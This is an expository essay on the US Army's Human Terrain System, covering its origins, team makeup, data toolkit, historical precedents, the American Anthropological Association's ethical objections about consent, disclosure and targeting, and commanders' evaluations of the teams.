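# The Army Human Terrain System and Its Lessons for AI Models of Civilian Populations

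## What the Human Terrain System was and how it worked

The Human Terrain System (HTS) was a United States Army program that placed small teams of civilian social scientists and military staff with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. The first team started work in February 2007, and the program ended in September 2014. Each Human Terrain Team (HTT) served the commander of a brigade (roughly 3,000 soldiers) or a Marine regiment. The team talked to local residents, tried to work out who held power among them and what they wanted, and advised the commander on how residents might react to military plans. After four years, HTS had about 30 teams, more than 530 staff and a budget of $150 million a year. Officers who worked with the teams often praised them, but the American Anthropological Association condemned the program in its first year.

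Human terrain is a military term for the population of an area, as described by social, cultural and political data. *Mapping Afghanistan's Human Terrain* (Case, 2010), an Army news story, called the program's analysts "the Army's social cartographers" and compared their work to mapping rough country. General David Petraeus, who helped rewrite the Army's approach to insurgency, used the same comparison. He argued that a commander who ignores the people will lose a war against insurgents, just as one who ignores hills and rivers will lose a conventional battle.

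### The problem the Army wanted to solve

Soon after invading Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army was fighting a counterinsurgency, a campaign against an armed movement that lives among civilians and relies on them. The outcome of such a campaign depends largely on whom the civilians support, but American soldiers knew very little about Iraqi civilians, and most spoke no Arabic. According to Newsweek (2013), each unit took what it had learned about tribes, families and local business with it when its tour ended, and the next unit had to start again.

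Ignorance of Iraqi culture led many Marines early in the war to mistake households that flew black flags for the enemy. They reasoned that if a white flag meant surrender, a black one must mean the opposite, but Shia families fly black flags as a religious symbol. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Welch said that several thousand Iraqis claimed to be tribal leaders, when only a few hundred were, and fewer than a dozen of those were the most important. An officer who backed an impostor insulted the real leaders and might turn them into enemies.

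The intelligence agencies were not much help. In 2005 a Pentagon team asked 15 of them about the tribes of Diyala, an Iraqi province northeast of Baghdad, and got wildly inconsistent answers. A brigade's own intelligence staff spent its days looking for insurgents. "We're so focused on the bad guy," one such officer said in Iraq in 2009.

Brigades had some specialists who dealt with civilians. *The Human Terrain System*, Sims's 2015 history for the Army War College Press, explains why these specialists left a gap. Civil Affairs teams managed projects such as road and building repairs, and in practice assessed local needs in fairly abstract terms. Psychological Operations teams delivered messages to the population but did not gather information in a way that shaped the brigade's plans.

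### From a laptop database to a team of people

By 2004 senior officers had begun to ask for cultural knowledge. Montgomery McFate, who held a doctorate in anthropology from Yale and worked at the Office of Naval Research, described this demand in *Anthropology and counterinsurgency* (2005). She cited Robert Scales, a retired major general, who had argued that Iraq called for "an exceptional ability to understand people, their culture, and their motivation." McFate later became the senior social scientist of HTS.

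The Army's first attempt was a database, called Cultural Preparation of the Environment, that soldiers could carry on a laptop. Hriar Cabayan, a Pentagon science adviser, recruited McFate in December 2004 to help build it. Its makers chose Diyala for the trial and set out to record the province's ethnic, religious and tribal divisions, along with each group's leaders and interests.

Colonel Steve Fondacaro tested the prototype in Iraq in the fall of 2005, and it failed. He found that brigade staffs already had more gadgets than they had time to learn, and that this one was likely to become "an expensive footrest." The staffs also lacked the background to check the entries or draw conclusions from them. Fondacaro thought brigades needed social scientists on site who could do the research themselves and turn it into plans.

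The more serious problem was checking the data. Even a perfect database would have been of doubtful use to officers who could not tell a good entry from a bad one. HTS started from the view that officers needed both cultural data and a person who could judge it.

Also in 2005, McFate and a co-author, Andrea Jackson, proposed a Pentagon "Office of Operational Cultural Knowledge" that would cost $6.5 million in its first year. Its social scientists would do fieldwork abroad, train units before they deployed, write studies of foreign societies and advise commanders on request. They would also maintain a database like the one Fondacaro was about to test. McFate soon argued for putting civilians in the field alongside soldiers.

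Several people claim credit for that idea. Don Smith, an Army Reserve captain, told *Newsweek* that it came to him at his kitchen table. Fondacaro said he was the one who pushed for it. Smith ran the pilot project from July 2005 to August 2006 under the Army's Training and Doctrine Command at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and Fondacaro then took over. In the fall of 2006, Jacob Kipp and colleagues at the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office published the design in the journal *Military Review*. They wanted a five-person team on the staff of each deployed brigade and a database that the team would fill.

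### Five teams become twenty-six

The Pentagon organization that fought roadside bombs provided the program's first funding, $20 million for a trial with five teams. The first team, AF1, joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division on 7 February 2007 at a base in Khost, a province in eastern Afghanistan.

The founders expected a two-year experiment but got about three months. In April 2007 the American headquarters in Iraq signed an urgent request for teams, and the command in Afghanistan signed another. In May US Central Command, which oversaw both wars, combined the two into a request for 26 teams, one with every Army brigade, Marine regiment and US division in both countries. Pentagon rules required the program to meet such an urgent request within a fiscal year.

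Central Command expanded the program fivefold because brigades plainly needed some kind of help, before anyone could know whether the teams would meet that need. When the headquarters in Iraq asked for teams, none had yet worked there; the first arrived that summer. The command in Afghanistan had worked with one team for about two months.

Praise from the field helped the program win funding. Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the brigade in Khost, credited AF1 with cutting his unit's combat operations by 60 to 70 percent. This was his own estimate, and Pentagon officials did not respond when critics asked for the data behind such claims. By the fall of 2007 the Defense Department had approved a $40 million expansion.

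McFate and Fondacaro called the jump a "catastrophic success" because they had to hire, train and deploy people while still inventing the organization. BAE Systems, a large defense contractor, did the early recruiting, and employees could earn about $250,000 a year. Green, writing in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, reports that many new employees were hired without an interview. The recruits ranged from excellent to hopeless.

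HTS became a permanent Army program in 2010, but the Army's regular budget covered only management, training, software and a research center in the United States. War funding paid for the teams themselves. *HTS Special Ops Summit* (2011), a briefing from the office of HTS director Colonel Sharon Hamilton, lists 31 teams in Afghanistan in December 2011. Of these, 23 were HTTs, 7 were analysis teams that combined the HTTs' findings, and 1 coordinated the rest. The last 10 teams in Iraq had left that August. HTS cost as much as $800 million over seven years.

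### Who served on a team

Kipp and colleagues had specified five people: a major or lieutenant colonel to lead, a cultural analyst with an advanced degree in anthropology or sociology, a regional specialist who spoke the local language, and a research manager and an analyst, both from military intelligence.

By 2011 team composition was less fixed. Each team had a leader and one or two each of social scientists, research managers and analysts. The analyst was generally a native speaker, according to DVIDS's *Human Terrain Team*, a military news story about a team in Iraq. Members served nine-month tours, and the program replaced them one at a time. The team stayed in place when a brigade rotated out, so in principle its local knowledge was no longer lost.

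Few members were anthropologists, although newspapers and critics often wrote about the program as if they all were. A team that a Newsweek reporter joined near Kandahar in 2009 included a Texan psychologist, a Marine veteran and someone aged 31 who had studied Central Asia at master's level. All three were new to Afghanistan. A team in Helmand had a lawyer, a specialist in information operations and a former FBI analyst with a doctorate in theology.

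Training could not close that gap. In 2009 recruits took four to five months of classes, including several weeks of regional study at a university. By 2011 the core course lasted 50 training days, about half of them on how to design, conduct and report research. Culture and language got 20 two-hour sessions, a total of only 40 hours for learning about Afghanistan.

In the final exercise in 2009, trainees studied the people of the Kansas-Missouri border as if the area were a rebel region. They interviewed mall walkers, students and a young woman who sold smoothies, and asked them about their customs, their worries and what offended them. The Newsweek reporter concluded that the program was teaching people to enter an unfamiliar place and gather information fast, although the Army had bought it as a source of cultural expertise. Quick research by newcomers can still be useful, depending on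 how many people they reach and how honestly those people answer.

### How a team answered a commander's question

The work began with a decision the brigade had to make. In one case from the Human Terrain System briefing, the military was considering closing a combat outpost and moving a district's government center. The team's task was to provide background on what local people thought about these changes.

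The questions a team received depended partly on which staff office it worked in. AF1 started in the brigade's intelligence office, a placement Schweitzer later called "dead wrong." The office classified too much of the research, and the team had little contact with the rest of the staff and risked being drawn into the selection of targets. The founders came to prefer the Effects Cell, the part of the staff that planned aid, building projects and work with local government.

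Once a team had a question, it could ask for help from the Research Reachback Center in the United States, where analysts worked from existing written sources. Team members then went out with military patrols. One member of the Kandahar team left the base two or three times a week, for half a day at a time. Teams relied mainly on qualitative methods, meaning conversation and observation, and the program wanted them to hear from ordinary villagers as well as village leaders. To collect quantitative data, HTS paid local contractors to run surveys across the country. One survey was about whether the Afghan government was ready to take over security and administration in a province.

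The people who conducted the interviews also analyzed them. Military intelligence normally gives those jobs to different people. The founders saw this as a real difference between Human Terrain work and military intelligence, because an analyst who was present knows the setting in which a villager spoke.

The result was usually a short document in a standard form. A leader profile described one influential person. A topical report covered a theme such as corruption or local government. A course-of-action analysis, the form the team used for the outpost, traced the likely second- and third-order effects of one or more of the commander's options.

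*Human Terrain Support for Current Operations* (Finney, 2010) gives an example of what a team could find that a count of attacks would miss. Residents of one Afghan province blamed the government for severe joblessness, and local leaders feared that men without work would take the insurgents' money. The team learned that many households lived on loans and on wages that relatives abroad sent home through *hawala*, an informal money transfer system. It also found that the prices of staple goods were rising rapidly.

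AF1's best-known advice was based on similar reasoning. The team noticed that one community had an unusual number of widows who depended on their sons, and that the sons joined the insurgents for pay because they had few other jobs to choose from. Soldiers set up job training for the widows. Newsweek reports that this reduced the supply of recruits but gives no recruitment figures, so the team's explanation of why the sons joined is easier to believe than the claim that the training reduced recruitment.

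Finished reports went onto several military networks, some secret and some not. From January to September 2011, 58 percent of all HTS products were unclassified, including 61 percent of those from the HTTs but only 28 percent of those from the research center in the United States. Afghans who spoke to a team therefore had no simple way of knowing who would read their answers.

### MAP-HT

The Mapping the Human Terrain toolkit, or MAP-HT, succeeded the laptop database, and the teams were supposed to add data to it as they worked. The 2006 design called for hundreds of categories of cultural data, and the teams were to collect information on political leaders, kinship groups, local economies and farming. The program's wider data scheme also covered religion, language, ethnicity, land use, water and significant events.

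A user could import records, extract information from written reports, chart the links between entries and plot them on a map. The links were the most important part. A report might mention an elder's tribe, but a linked record let the next team find his allies and relatives without reading everything earlier teams had written. Disputes took more explaining, so teams described them in written reports. One report covers an interview with a leading elder, who the team hoped would mediate between the district council, the government and residents who had sided with its enemies.

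In practice, MAP-HT was a modest part of the program. The Defense Department allotted it a total of $4.5 million for 2007 to 2009. By the end of 2011, its users had posted just over 10,000 entries, but only 7 of the 31 teams in Afghanistan were producing work with it.

Accounts of the data's purpose differed. McFate said in a 2007 radio interview that the program did not exist to identify "bad actors," since the military had an intelligence apparatus for that. The Defense Department's budget request for MAP-HT said the data would help reduce roadside bombings and "surface the insurgent IED networks," and that units would use it as "an element of combat power." In a February 2007 presentation, a Pentagon weapons official claimed that mapping the human terrain "enables the entire kill chain," the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Neither document proves that anyone used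 a team's files to choose a target, but they show that parts of the Pentagon wanted more from the data than McFate described.

Engineers also wanted human terrain data. Barry Silverman, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was building population models, which are computer systems that estimate or predict how groups of people think, move or act. His simulated leaders and followers had religious feelings, political loyalties and responses to hunger or fear. In 2007 he called the data "an invaluable resource" for making them realistic, although he had apparently not received any. Purdue University had simulations of Iraq and Afghanistan, each with about five million elements representing people, mosques, hospitals and pipelines. Fondacaro had found that soldiers could not check a database of tribes, and a simulation built on that database would have been even harder to check.

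### The name and two precedents

Critics disliked the program's name almost as much as the program itself. They argued that terrain is something an army seizes and holds, and that the phrase turned living people into ground. One team leader in Iraq said his team explained the human side of a place "just like a map analyst" explains its bridges and rivers, which was much like what the critics feared. They also traced the phrase to a 1968 congressional report on the Black Panthers and other militant groups, which referred to guerrillas' "control of the human terrain." The critics relied on a linguistic theory that such words shape conduct, without evidence about how soldiers behaved. But the Army also seems to have had doubts about the phrase. In February 2007, the month AF1 reached Khost, an Army memo on terminology advised writers to use "civil considerations" instead.

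Both sides also argued from history, including the case of Project Camelot. In 1964 the Army hired a research office at American University in Washington to find out whether social scientists could build a general model of society that would predict internal wars in developing countries and identify ways to prevent them. The contract was worth $4 million to $6 million over three to four years. Researchers would supply data for a large computer database, and the office hoped eventually to automate the forecasts. Hugo Nutini, a consultant to the project, approached scholars in Chile and concealed the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a sociologist who had refused an invitation to join, produced the letter that exposed it. After an outcry, the Defense Department canceled Camelot in July 1965, before the forecasts could be automated, though it continued similar research more discreetly. To later critics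 of HTS, the affair showed how a hidden military sponsor can bring suspicion on every foreign researcher.

The second precedent, which the program's own designers cited, came from Vietnam. Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support, or CORDS, was an American effort to win over South Vietnamese villagers. Its deadlier counterpart, the Phoenix Program, used local information to find members of the Viet Cong's civilian organization for capture or assassination. In 1967 intelligence staff entered 3,000 names into an IBM computer, and the system that grew from this list recorded suspects' aliases, birthplaces and party positions. By the critics' count, Phoenix killed more than 26,000 people by 1972, including civilians. Kipp and colleagues nevertheless called HTS "a CORDS for the 21st Century" in the title of their 2006 article. They judged CORDS a success that had started too late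 and ended too soon, and they did not discuss the Phoenix killings. They also wrote that the new program's databases would eventually go to the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan. South Vietnamese officials had sometimes used Phoenix to get rid of their political opponents.

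## The anthropologists' ethical objections and the replies

In a statement of 31 October, when the first team had been in Khost for less than nine months, the American Anthropological Association (2007) declared HTS "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise." The association's case rested mainly on what researchers owe to the people they study. Defenders of the program usually replied that the teams would save lives, and treated this as a complete answer, though it meets only some of the objections.

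### Two inquiries

The association had begun to worry about military work before HTS existed. In November 2005 its Executive Board set up a commission on anthropology's ties to national security work, known as CEAUSSIC, partly to settle whether the association's newsletter should print job advertisements from intelligence agencies. The commission's eight members disagreed about military work. Kerry Fosher worked for Marine Corps Intelligence Activity, and Laura McNamara worked for Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons lab. In the summer of 2007, David Price, another member, helped found the Network of Concerned Anthropologists to oppose anthropological work for counterinsurgency and direct combat support.

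*Final Report* (Peacock, Albro and colleagues, 2007) describes how the commission interviewed anthropologists who worked for military and intelligence agencies and compared the ethics codes of neighboring disciplines. HTS came up late, when the members had been arguing over a hypothetical case in which an anthropologist does fieldwork among local people to support military operations, and they learned that the Army was hiring people to do such work. They had time only to discuss what they could find out about the program, and admitted that they "did not carefully study the HTS program."

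On 10 October 2007 the commission told the Board not to let press coverage or angry members pressure it into acting "until all the facts are in." Nine days later, expecting members to act anyway, the commission suggested a preemptive statement and supplied draft wording. The Board published its statement on 31 October, four days before the date on the commission's report. It acknowledged that its evidence came from the public record and from comments by the commission. Small Wars Journal, a website about insurgency and irregular war, responded to the news with "Hmm" because the association was still investigating.

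The Board softened the commission's draft, which had called it "impossible" to do fieldwork in HTS that met the association's ethics code. The Board wrote only that the program was "likely" to put anthropologists in violation of the code. This change was wise, because nobody at the association had watched a team at work. Even without such observation, though, it is clear that interviewing people while traveling with an Army convoy will cause problems.

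CEAUSSIC's second inquiry, which took about a year and ended in December 2009, examined HTS itself. According to Circling the Lion's Den (2009), a blog that followed the program, the commission counted 417 employees, of whom 49 had doctorates and 135 had master's degrees. It described fieldwork in which military missions determined the questions, no outsider reviewed the methods, and researchers collected data for counterinsurgency, during a war, from people who might feel coerced. The commission concluded that such work "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology." It advised the association to stress to job seekers that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, in a passage quoted on the website of the documentary Human Terrain.

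This was a verdict on what counts as anthropology. Taken literally, it did not apply to most team members, because a psychologist or a former FBI analyst had never promised to follow an anthropologists' code. But the duties in that code apply to other professions too, since no interviewer should trick villagers into talking or get them killed for it.

Pierce and Kerr (2012), who had served with HTS, complained that most of the debate relied on people with no direct experience of the program. This was a fair objection to critics' claims about what the teams did, but a weaker one to claims about how the Army had set up the job, which outsiders could learn from the program's design.

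### Saying who is asking

The ethics code required anthropologists to tell people who they were and what they were doing. The Board argued that a contractor in a war zone could not always do this, because villagers might not be able to distinguish her from the soldiers around her. Some team members wore fatigues, and some carried weapons.

Defenders could find a good reply in the commission's own memo of 10 October. In it, Peacock and colleagues assured the Board that HTS anthropologists did no covert work and "are open with local communities about their affiliation." The commission had not checked this in the field, and some journalists reported otherwise. Still, an anthropologist who arrives in an American convoy is not hiding the sponsor from the people under study. Such concealment had happened in Chile with Project Camelot, and it was part of the commission's worst case, the combination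 Fosher marked as most worrying in her table of the ways an anthropologist might work with a security agency.

So the Board's factual premise looks doubtful. But under the code, researchers should disclose more than their name and employer. A farmer may know that the US Army is asking about his landlord but not whether his answer will go to an aid officer or to someone planning a raid. Often the team member could not have told him. The commission had listed this among its red flags, noting that researchers cannot explain the risks of an interview if they do not know who will use it. The Board's objection about disclosure would have been much stronger if it had included this point.

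### Serving the brigade and the village

Under the code in force in 2007, an anthropologist's "primary ethical obligations" were to the people she studied and worked with. An HTS anthropologist also had a duty to the brigade that she advised and that protected her. The commission noted that to give useful advice she would have to study the soldiers as well, so she would have two sets of research subjects, some of whom were trying to kill each other. Anthropologists had ended up in such positions by accident before and had to get out of them, but HTS recruits would be entering one knowingly.

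Adam Silverman, a social scientist who served with HTS in Iraq, saw no conflict between his duties to the brigade and to residents. An army fighting a counterinsurgency needs residents' support, so he thought serving the brigade well usually meant speaking up for them. "My job in Iraq was to represent the population," he wrote in a 2009 essay that Inside Higher Ed later quoted. He told the brigade what residents wanted and how they would react to a plan, and he always argued for options that did not involve killing. On patrol, his team also found several archaeological sites and saved one that was due for development.

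Silverman's duties to the brigade and to the people he interviewed must have been compatible much of the time. Job training for Afghan widows, for example, served both sides. But an ethics code is needed for the times when the two sides want different things. Suppose that residents want an outpost closed and the commander keeps it open. Silverman can argue for the residents and lose, and his next report will then help the brigade run an outpost that the people he interviewed did not want. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and another founder of the Network, described the problem with a proverb: "he who pays the piper calls the tune." The Board claimed only that the duties "may" conflict, so Silverman's good evidence that they often did not is compatible with its statement.

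### Consent near armed soldiers

Informed consent is agreement to take part in research, given freely and with knowledge of who is asking and why. People under occupation may be afraid to refuse a questioner who has an armed escort, so their agreement may not be free. The Board concluded that their consent was "compromised." Ed Liebow, the association's executive director, went further when the program closed. He thought no one could obtain fully informed and uncoerced consent in a combat theater, because "you are surrounded by armed combatants."

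Liebow's version is too broad, because it would also apply to reporters who interview civilians in war zones, sometimes with soldiers a few yards away, and few people call that coercion. Evidently, not everyone was intimidated either. Sims describes how Ryan Evans, an HTS member, was crossing a wheat field in Helmand with a British patrol in 2011 to avoid mined footpaths when an Afghan man shouted at them that the British had told farmers to grow wheat instead of poppy and were now walking through it. Team members also reported that some people declined to talk to them.

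These cases disprove the claim that free consent is impossible near soldiers, but they do little to help an interviewer decide whether a particular "yes" came from willingness or fear. The Board said more carefully that consent in a war zone is hard to take "at face value," and the team's good intentions do not change that. The comparison with reporters also fails in one respect, because a reporter does not normally give her notes to the unit's commander.

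The consent problem should have worried even officers who cared nothing for anthropological ethics, because coercion also makes the data unreliable. A man who is afraid to refuse an interview is probably afraid to say what he thinks of the district governor.

### From findings to targets

The Board's fourth objection was the most serious. Team members gave field commanders information about communities, which the commanders could use when deciding whom to attack. If they did, the anthropologist would have harmed the people she studied, which the code forbade.

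HTS said on its website that its role was "neither to directly assist in lethal targeting of insurgents" nor to collect intelligence that soldiers could act on. McFate had said much the same in a 2007 radio interview. Some team members later described turning down requests for help with targeting.

Price told *Time* in December 2009 that the Army appeared to be using anthropological information to target the enemy. He and other critics cited an HTS anthropologist who had told the *Dallas Morning News* that she would not mind if her information helped soldiers kill or capture an insurgent. This was thin evidence, because her remark described her attitude and did not connect any particular interview to a raid.

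The denial was also weak because it concerned the program's purpose. An officer who wants to find a man can use a profile of him whatever its author intended. The commission had argued that no one in a war zone can separate "research subjects" from "targets" in advance, since the same person may turn out to be both. The Army also linked HTS to intelligence work by calling it an "intelligence enabling capability." The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Intelligence and the Human Terrain System* noted that the Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin* devoted an entire issue to HTS.

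Critics who called HTS a targeting program in disguise did not show that it was one. The Board made the weaker claim that the work created a risk, and no one at HTS gave a convincing reason to doubt this.

The anthropologist in the Dallas paper had offered a better defense than the official one. Some people in the war were "looking for bad guys to kill," she said, and she preferred that they not do it "in a vacuum." By her reasoning, soldiers would pick targets anyway, and they would kill fewer of the wrong people if they understood the place. In effect, she granted that the findings might end up in a targeting file but denied that this left the population worse off. She may well have been right. But an anthropologist's duty is to the particular people who talked to her, and one of them could be in that file. The code did not allow her to give up one informant to spare several of his neighbors.

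### Danger to anthropologists elsewhere

The Board also worried that HTS would endanger anthropologists outside the program and anyone seen talking to them. Many people abroad already suspected American researchers of spying, and a program that openly joined anthropology to the US Army would confirm that suspicion.

One could answer that the damage predated HTS. Camelot had collapsed in 1965, and in 1970 stolen documents implicated several social scientists in secret counterinsurgency work in Thailand. McFate traced anthropology's ties to the military much further back, calling it in 2005 "a discipline invented to support warfighting in the tribal zone." If foreigners had believed for decades that anthropology served the military, five or even thirty Army teams could hardly make things much worse. This defense of HTS is rather awkward because McFate was the program's senior social scientist,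 and the Board was afraid that foreigners would read statements like hers.

The fear was reasonable, but neither side measured the risk. The Board named no researcher whom HTS had put in danger, and defenders had no evidence that field sites were as safe as before. As a partial remedy, the commission suggested asking the Army to agree in writing not to use the word "anthropology" for HTS. Few team members were anthropologists, so the Army would have lost very little by agreeing. Two years later the commission was still objecting that HTS was defining the word inside the Pentagon.

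### Three jobs and one notebook

By 2009 the commission had a broader objection to HTS. As ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) summarizes it, the program's goals of supporting counterinsurgency, collecting intelligence and providing research data were irreconcilable.

Suppose an elder mentions that his nephew has joined the insurgents. A researcher would omit the nephew's name from her notes or disguise it. An intelligence collector would record the name and pass it on. An adviser who wants the brigade to win might suggest sending someone to talk to the nephew, or using the elder to put pressure on him. Each response is reasonable for that job, but one person cannot do all three, and the elder does not know whether he is talking to a researcher, a collector or an adviser.

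The program's founders tried to address this by moving teams out of the intelligence office. The move probably changed the questions a team received, but it could not control what happened to a report once the brigade had it. James Greer, the program's deputy director, acknowledged that a brigade's planning was classified, which restricted what team members could write about it. People interviewed for a report might therefore never learn what the Army had done with their answers.

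Defenders of HTS can fairly point out that no researcher controls her findings forever, as Fosher conceded in the notes to her table. The CIA, for example, can buy a published ethnography. But a published ethnography usually disguises its informants and comes out long after the interviews, and its subjects may be able to read it. An HTS leader profile named a living man and went directly to the armed force in his district. In 2007, the commission had warned against collecting names and personal details where "targeting is a very real possibility."

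Ben Wintersteen, a supporter of the program with a master's degree in anthropology, had just finished HTS training when he spoke to Time. He expected strong pressure on anthropologists in the field to give up the people they studied, and he said there was "no way to know" when someone broke the ethical guidelines. This was a forecast, since he had not yet deployed, but it came from someone who had volunteered to go. The objection about control of the data has the weakest replies, because almost everyone who described the system agreed on how it worked.

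### Did the law require a review?

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs) that check research on people before it begins. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule govern these boards. In October 2007 the anthropologist Thomas Strong tried to find out whether any IRB had looked at HTS. He reported in Savage Minds' *Human Terrain and the IRB Puzzle* (2007) that apparently none had.

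Strong had first written to Marcus Griffin, a professor at Christopher Newport University in Virginia who was about to deploy with HTS. Griffin replied that his work came under the Defense Department's regulations, so he did not need his university's approval. Strong found that those regulations matched the Common Rule, apparently word for word. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, had put them into effect for Pentagon research in 2002. Being abroad did not exempt the work, because the department's *32 CFR 219* also covers federally supported research outside the United States. The university's provost declined to comment on Griffin's "military duties."

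Fondacaro's better argument was that the rule exempts research consisting of surveys, interviews or observation of public behavior, and that HTS did little else. He added that Army lawyers had not yet given final guidance.

However, the exemption does not apply if the researcher records answers in a way that can identify the person and disclosure of those answers could expose the person to criminal or civil liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. An anonymous survey about whether the Afghan government was ready to run a province would probably be exempt. A leader profile names its subject, so it meets the first condition, and it could easily meet the second in Afghanistan, where a farmer who admits to growing poppy has confessed to a crime.

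The list of harms is odd when applied to a war. It covers liability and damage to finances, employment and reputation, which an American might risk by answering a survey, but omits the risk of being shot by a neighbor for talking to foreigners. The drafters evidently did not have battlefield interviews in mind. According to the American Anthropological Association's *Institutional Review Boards and Anthropology*, the regulations began as a way to protect people in biomedical research.

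Strong assumed that a review board must at least look at a project to decide whether it is exempt. Zachary Schrag corrected him in *Pentagon Says IRB Review Not Needed for War Zone Anthropology* (Institutional Review Blog, 2007). The government lawyers who proposed the exemptions in 1979 did not require anyone independent to confirm a researcher's own judgment, and as late as 1988 federal health officials let each institution choose who would decide. The federal office that oversaw such research issued guidance only in 1995 that someone other than the researcher should check. Schrag concluded that this office, not the Pentagon, had departed from the original intention. He also doubted that critics would be happier if three members of a Defense Department board, perhaps none of them anthropologists, had approved HTS, and he wanted the anthropology profession to judge it instead.

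Schrag was probably right that Fondacaro could lawfully make the initial decision, but Fondacaro may not have decided correctly for every product, and his decision on the leader profiles looks like a mistake. HTS might have argued that it was not doing research, since the rule defines research as systematic investigation meant to add to general knowledge. Fondacaro did not make that argument with Strong, and it would have been uncomfortable, because a program that interviews people systematically and insists that it is not doing research starts to sound like intelligence collection.

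A review would have been a good idea even if the law did not require one. The commission knew that most anthropologists find review boards a nuisance, but it still advised them to welcome a board's review of government work near classified projects. It called sponsors who refuse such a review "suspect (or dreadfully naïve)." Strong found it absurd that an anthropologist with a civilian grant to study Melanesian cosmology might need a board's approval, while one who interviewed people in a civil war, armed and in uniform, did not.

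In 2007 the commission also noticed that anthropologists were starting to help build "predictive" models and simulations for policymakers. It could not say how the ethics code or the human-subjects rules applied to this work. The modelers might affect people's lives without meeting them, and nobody had worked out who should ask those people for consent.

### Lives saved, and the cost of staying out

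McFate's main defense sidestepped the objections. When critics accused her of militarizing anthropology, she replied that she was instead bringing anthropology to the military, and that an army that understood people would have less need to shoot them. Fondacaro argued that the Army was good at treating the symptoms of an insurgency, such as armed groups and roadside bombs, and that HTS would study the disease, which was whatever made people tolerate or support the insurgents.

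The defenders are in effect arguing that the benefits were worth it, which doesn't show that consent was free or that the data were safe. If a team really prevented dozens of deaths, many people would forgive some badly informed consent, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. The commission acknowledged that direct work with troops might help local people by reducing conflict, but concluded that such work was unlikely to fit the code.

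Much depends on whether the teams saved lives, and in 2007 the main evidence was Colonel Schweitzer's own estimate of the fall in his brigade's combat operations. It also depends on whether commanders take the advice. The commission recalled Alexander Leighton, a social scientist who worked for the US government in the Second World War, came away bitter, and said that administrators use social science the way a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination." A commander who already wants a raid can likewise use cultural advice to justify it.

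Wintersteen argued that the association's condemnation kept away the people who might have made HTS careful and competent, and that soldiers and local residents would suffer as a result. His training class of about 50 had some 13 social scientists, five of them with doctorates. Juliana Geran Pilon made a similar argument in *Book Review. Anthropologists in Arms*, her review of a book by the philosopher George Lucas of the US Naval Academy. She found it ironic that anthropologists wanted to keep their distance just as policymakers were learning to value cultural knowledge.

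This is partly right. The association could not punish anyone for joining, but its disapproval must have put off some good candidates, and Fondacaro admitted that recruits with regional expertise were "very rare." Better recruits would have asked better questions and perhaps pushed back harder on bad requests. But they would still have arrived with an armed escort and handed their reports to a brigade. The problems with consent and data came from the design of the job, and hiring people with doctorates would not have fixed them.

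The military had other ways to learn about local cultures besides HTS. Ben Connable, a Marine officer who had criticized the program, wanted the military to train its own people in culture. Liebow pointed out that anthropologists publish their work and that the Army is free to read it. He was content for research to inform planning well before a battle, but "not in the tip of the spear." Both alternatives are slower than a team on the spot, and a colonel in 2007 could not have learned from either what the people in a particular valley thought of their police. But both would have avoided the worst of the ethical problems.

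### The program, the wars and military work in general

The Board weakened its case when, after five objections about research ethics, it described the setting as "a war that is widely recognized as a denial of human rights." Readers who supported the war could dismiss the whole statement as politics. The commission had advised the Board to stick to the ethical problems of HTS. In its own report, the commission observed that anthropologists had served gladly in the Second World War, a "good" war, but condemned such service in Vietnam, a "bad" one, and it warned against judging the ethics of such work by whether one approves of the war.

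The commission was right to separate objections to how HTS worked from objections to the war itself. The objections about consent and control of data would apply to an HTS team even in a just war. An objection to the war applies equally to the Army's cooks and truck drivers, and better consent forms would not address it. Roberto González, a prominent critic and another founder of the Network, made the second kind of objection. He called HTS "a propaganda tool" that made the occupations look benevolent to liberal Americans, which might be true even if every team had behaved perfectly.

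The Network opposed work in counterinsurgency and direct combat support, while the association's objection was narrower. Pilon wrote that the association "strongly disapproves" of collaboration with the military, but it had disapproved of only one program. The commission found "nothing inherently unethical" in security work. It accepted anthropologists teaching a platoon about Iraqi culture, studying the military as an organization, or advising on how to protect ancient sites in wartime, so long as they followed the code. It also discussed an anthropologist who helps special forces deliver medicine to a remote Afghan town and is not allowed to publish an account of it. The restriction raises a question about academic openness, but the commission considered this work quite different from advising on how to infiltrate local institutions.

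The Society for Applied Anthropology, whose members use anthropology outside universities, said it was not equipped to decide whether HTS broke any discipline's rules. It saw no conflict with its own ethics code, though critics thought it had misread the code.

The HTS affair also led the association to replace its old code with seven principles in 2012. They begin with doing no harm and being open and honest about one's work, including who is paying for it, and they still require informed consent. The association calls obligations to research participants "usually primary" when loyalties conflict, which leaves some room for the kind of judgment Silverman said he was making. The principles are stricter about secrecy and rule out secret research that deceives participants about its sponsor or purpose. The association also calls "compartmented" research ethically problematic. In this kind of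 research, each researcher sees only her own part of the project, so she cannot tell the people she interviews what their answers are for.

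## What commanders told evaluators

Most commanders who had a Human Terrain Team said it helped them. *The Way Ahead for Human Terrain Teams* (Lamb, Orton, Davies and colleagues, 2013) compares commanders' answers from four studies dated 2008 to 2013, the last of which Lamb and colleagues ran at the National Defense University in Washington. Only 5 of the 69 answers in its tally were flatly negative. The tally is good evidence that commanders were satisfied with their teams, but much weaker evidence that the teams saved lives, which was the basis of the defenders' case against the anthropologists.

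### The four studies

The first evaluation came from three faculty members at West Point, the Army's officer academy. In 2008 Cindy Jebb, Laurel Hummel and Tania Chacho reported on a trip to Iraq for the intelligence office of the Training and Doctrine Command, which ran HTS. The tally lists four commanders from their report, all of whom valued their teams highly. The historian Brian Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, quotes their finding that commanders and staff appreciated "the alternative perspective HTTs bring." Some team members had earned enough trust to act as special advisers. But four commanders are too few to represent all of Iraq, where the program had to withdraw one of its first five teams after it fell apart.

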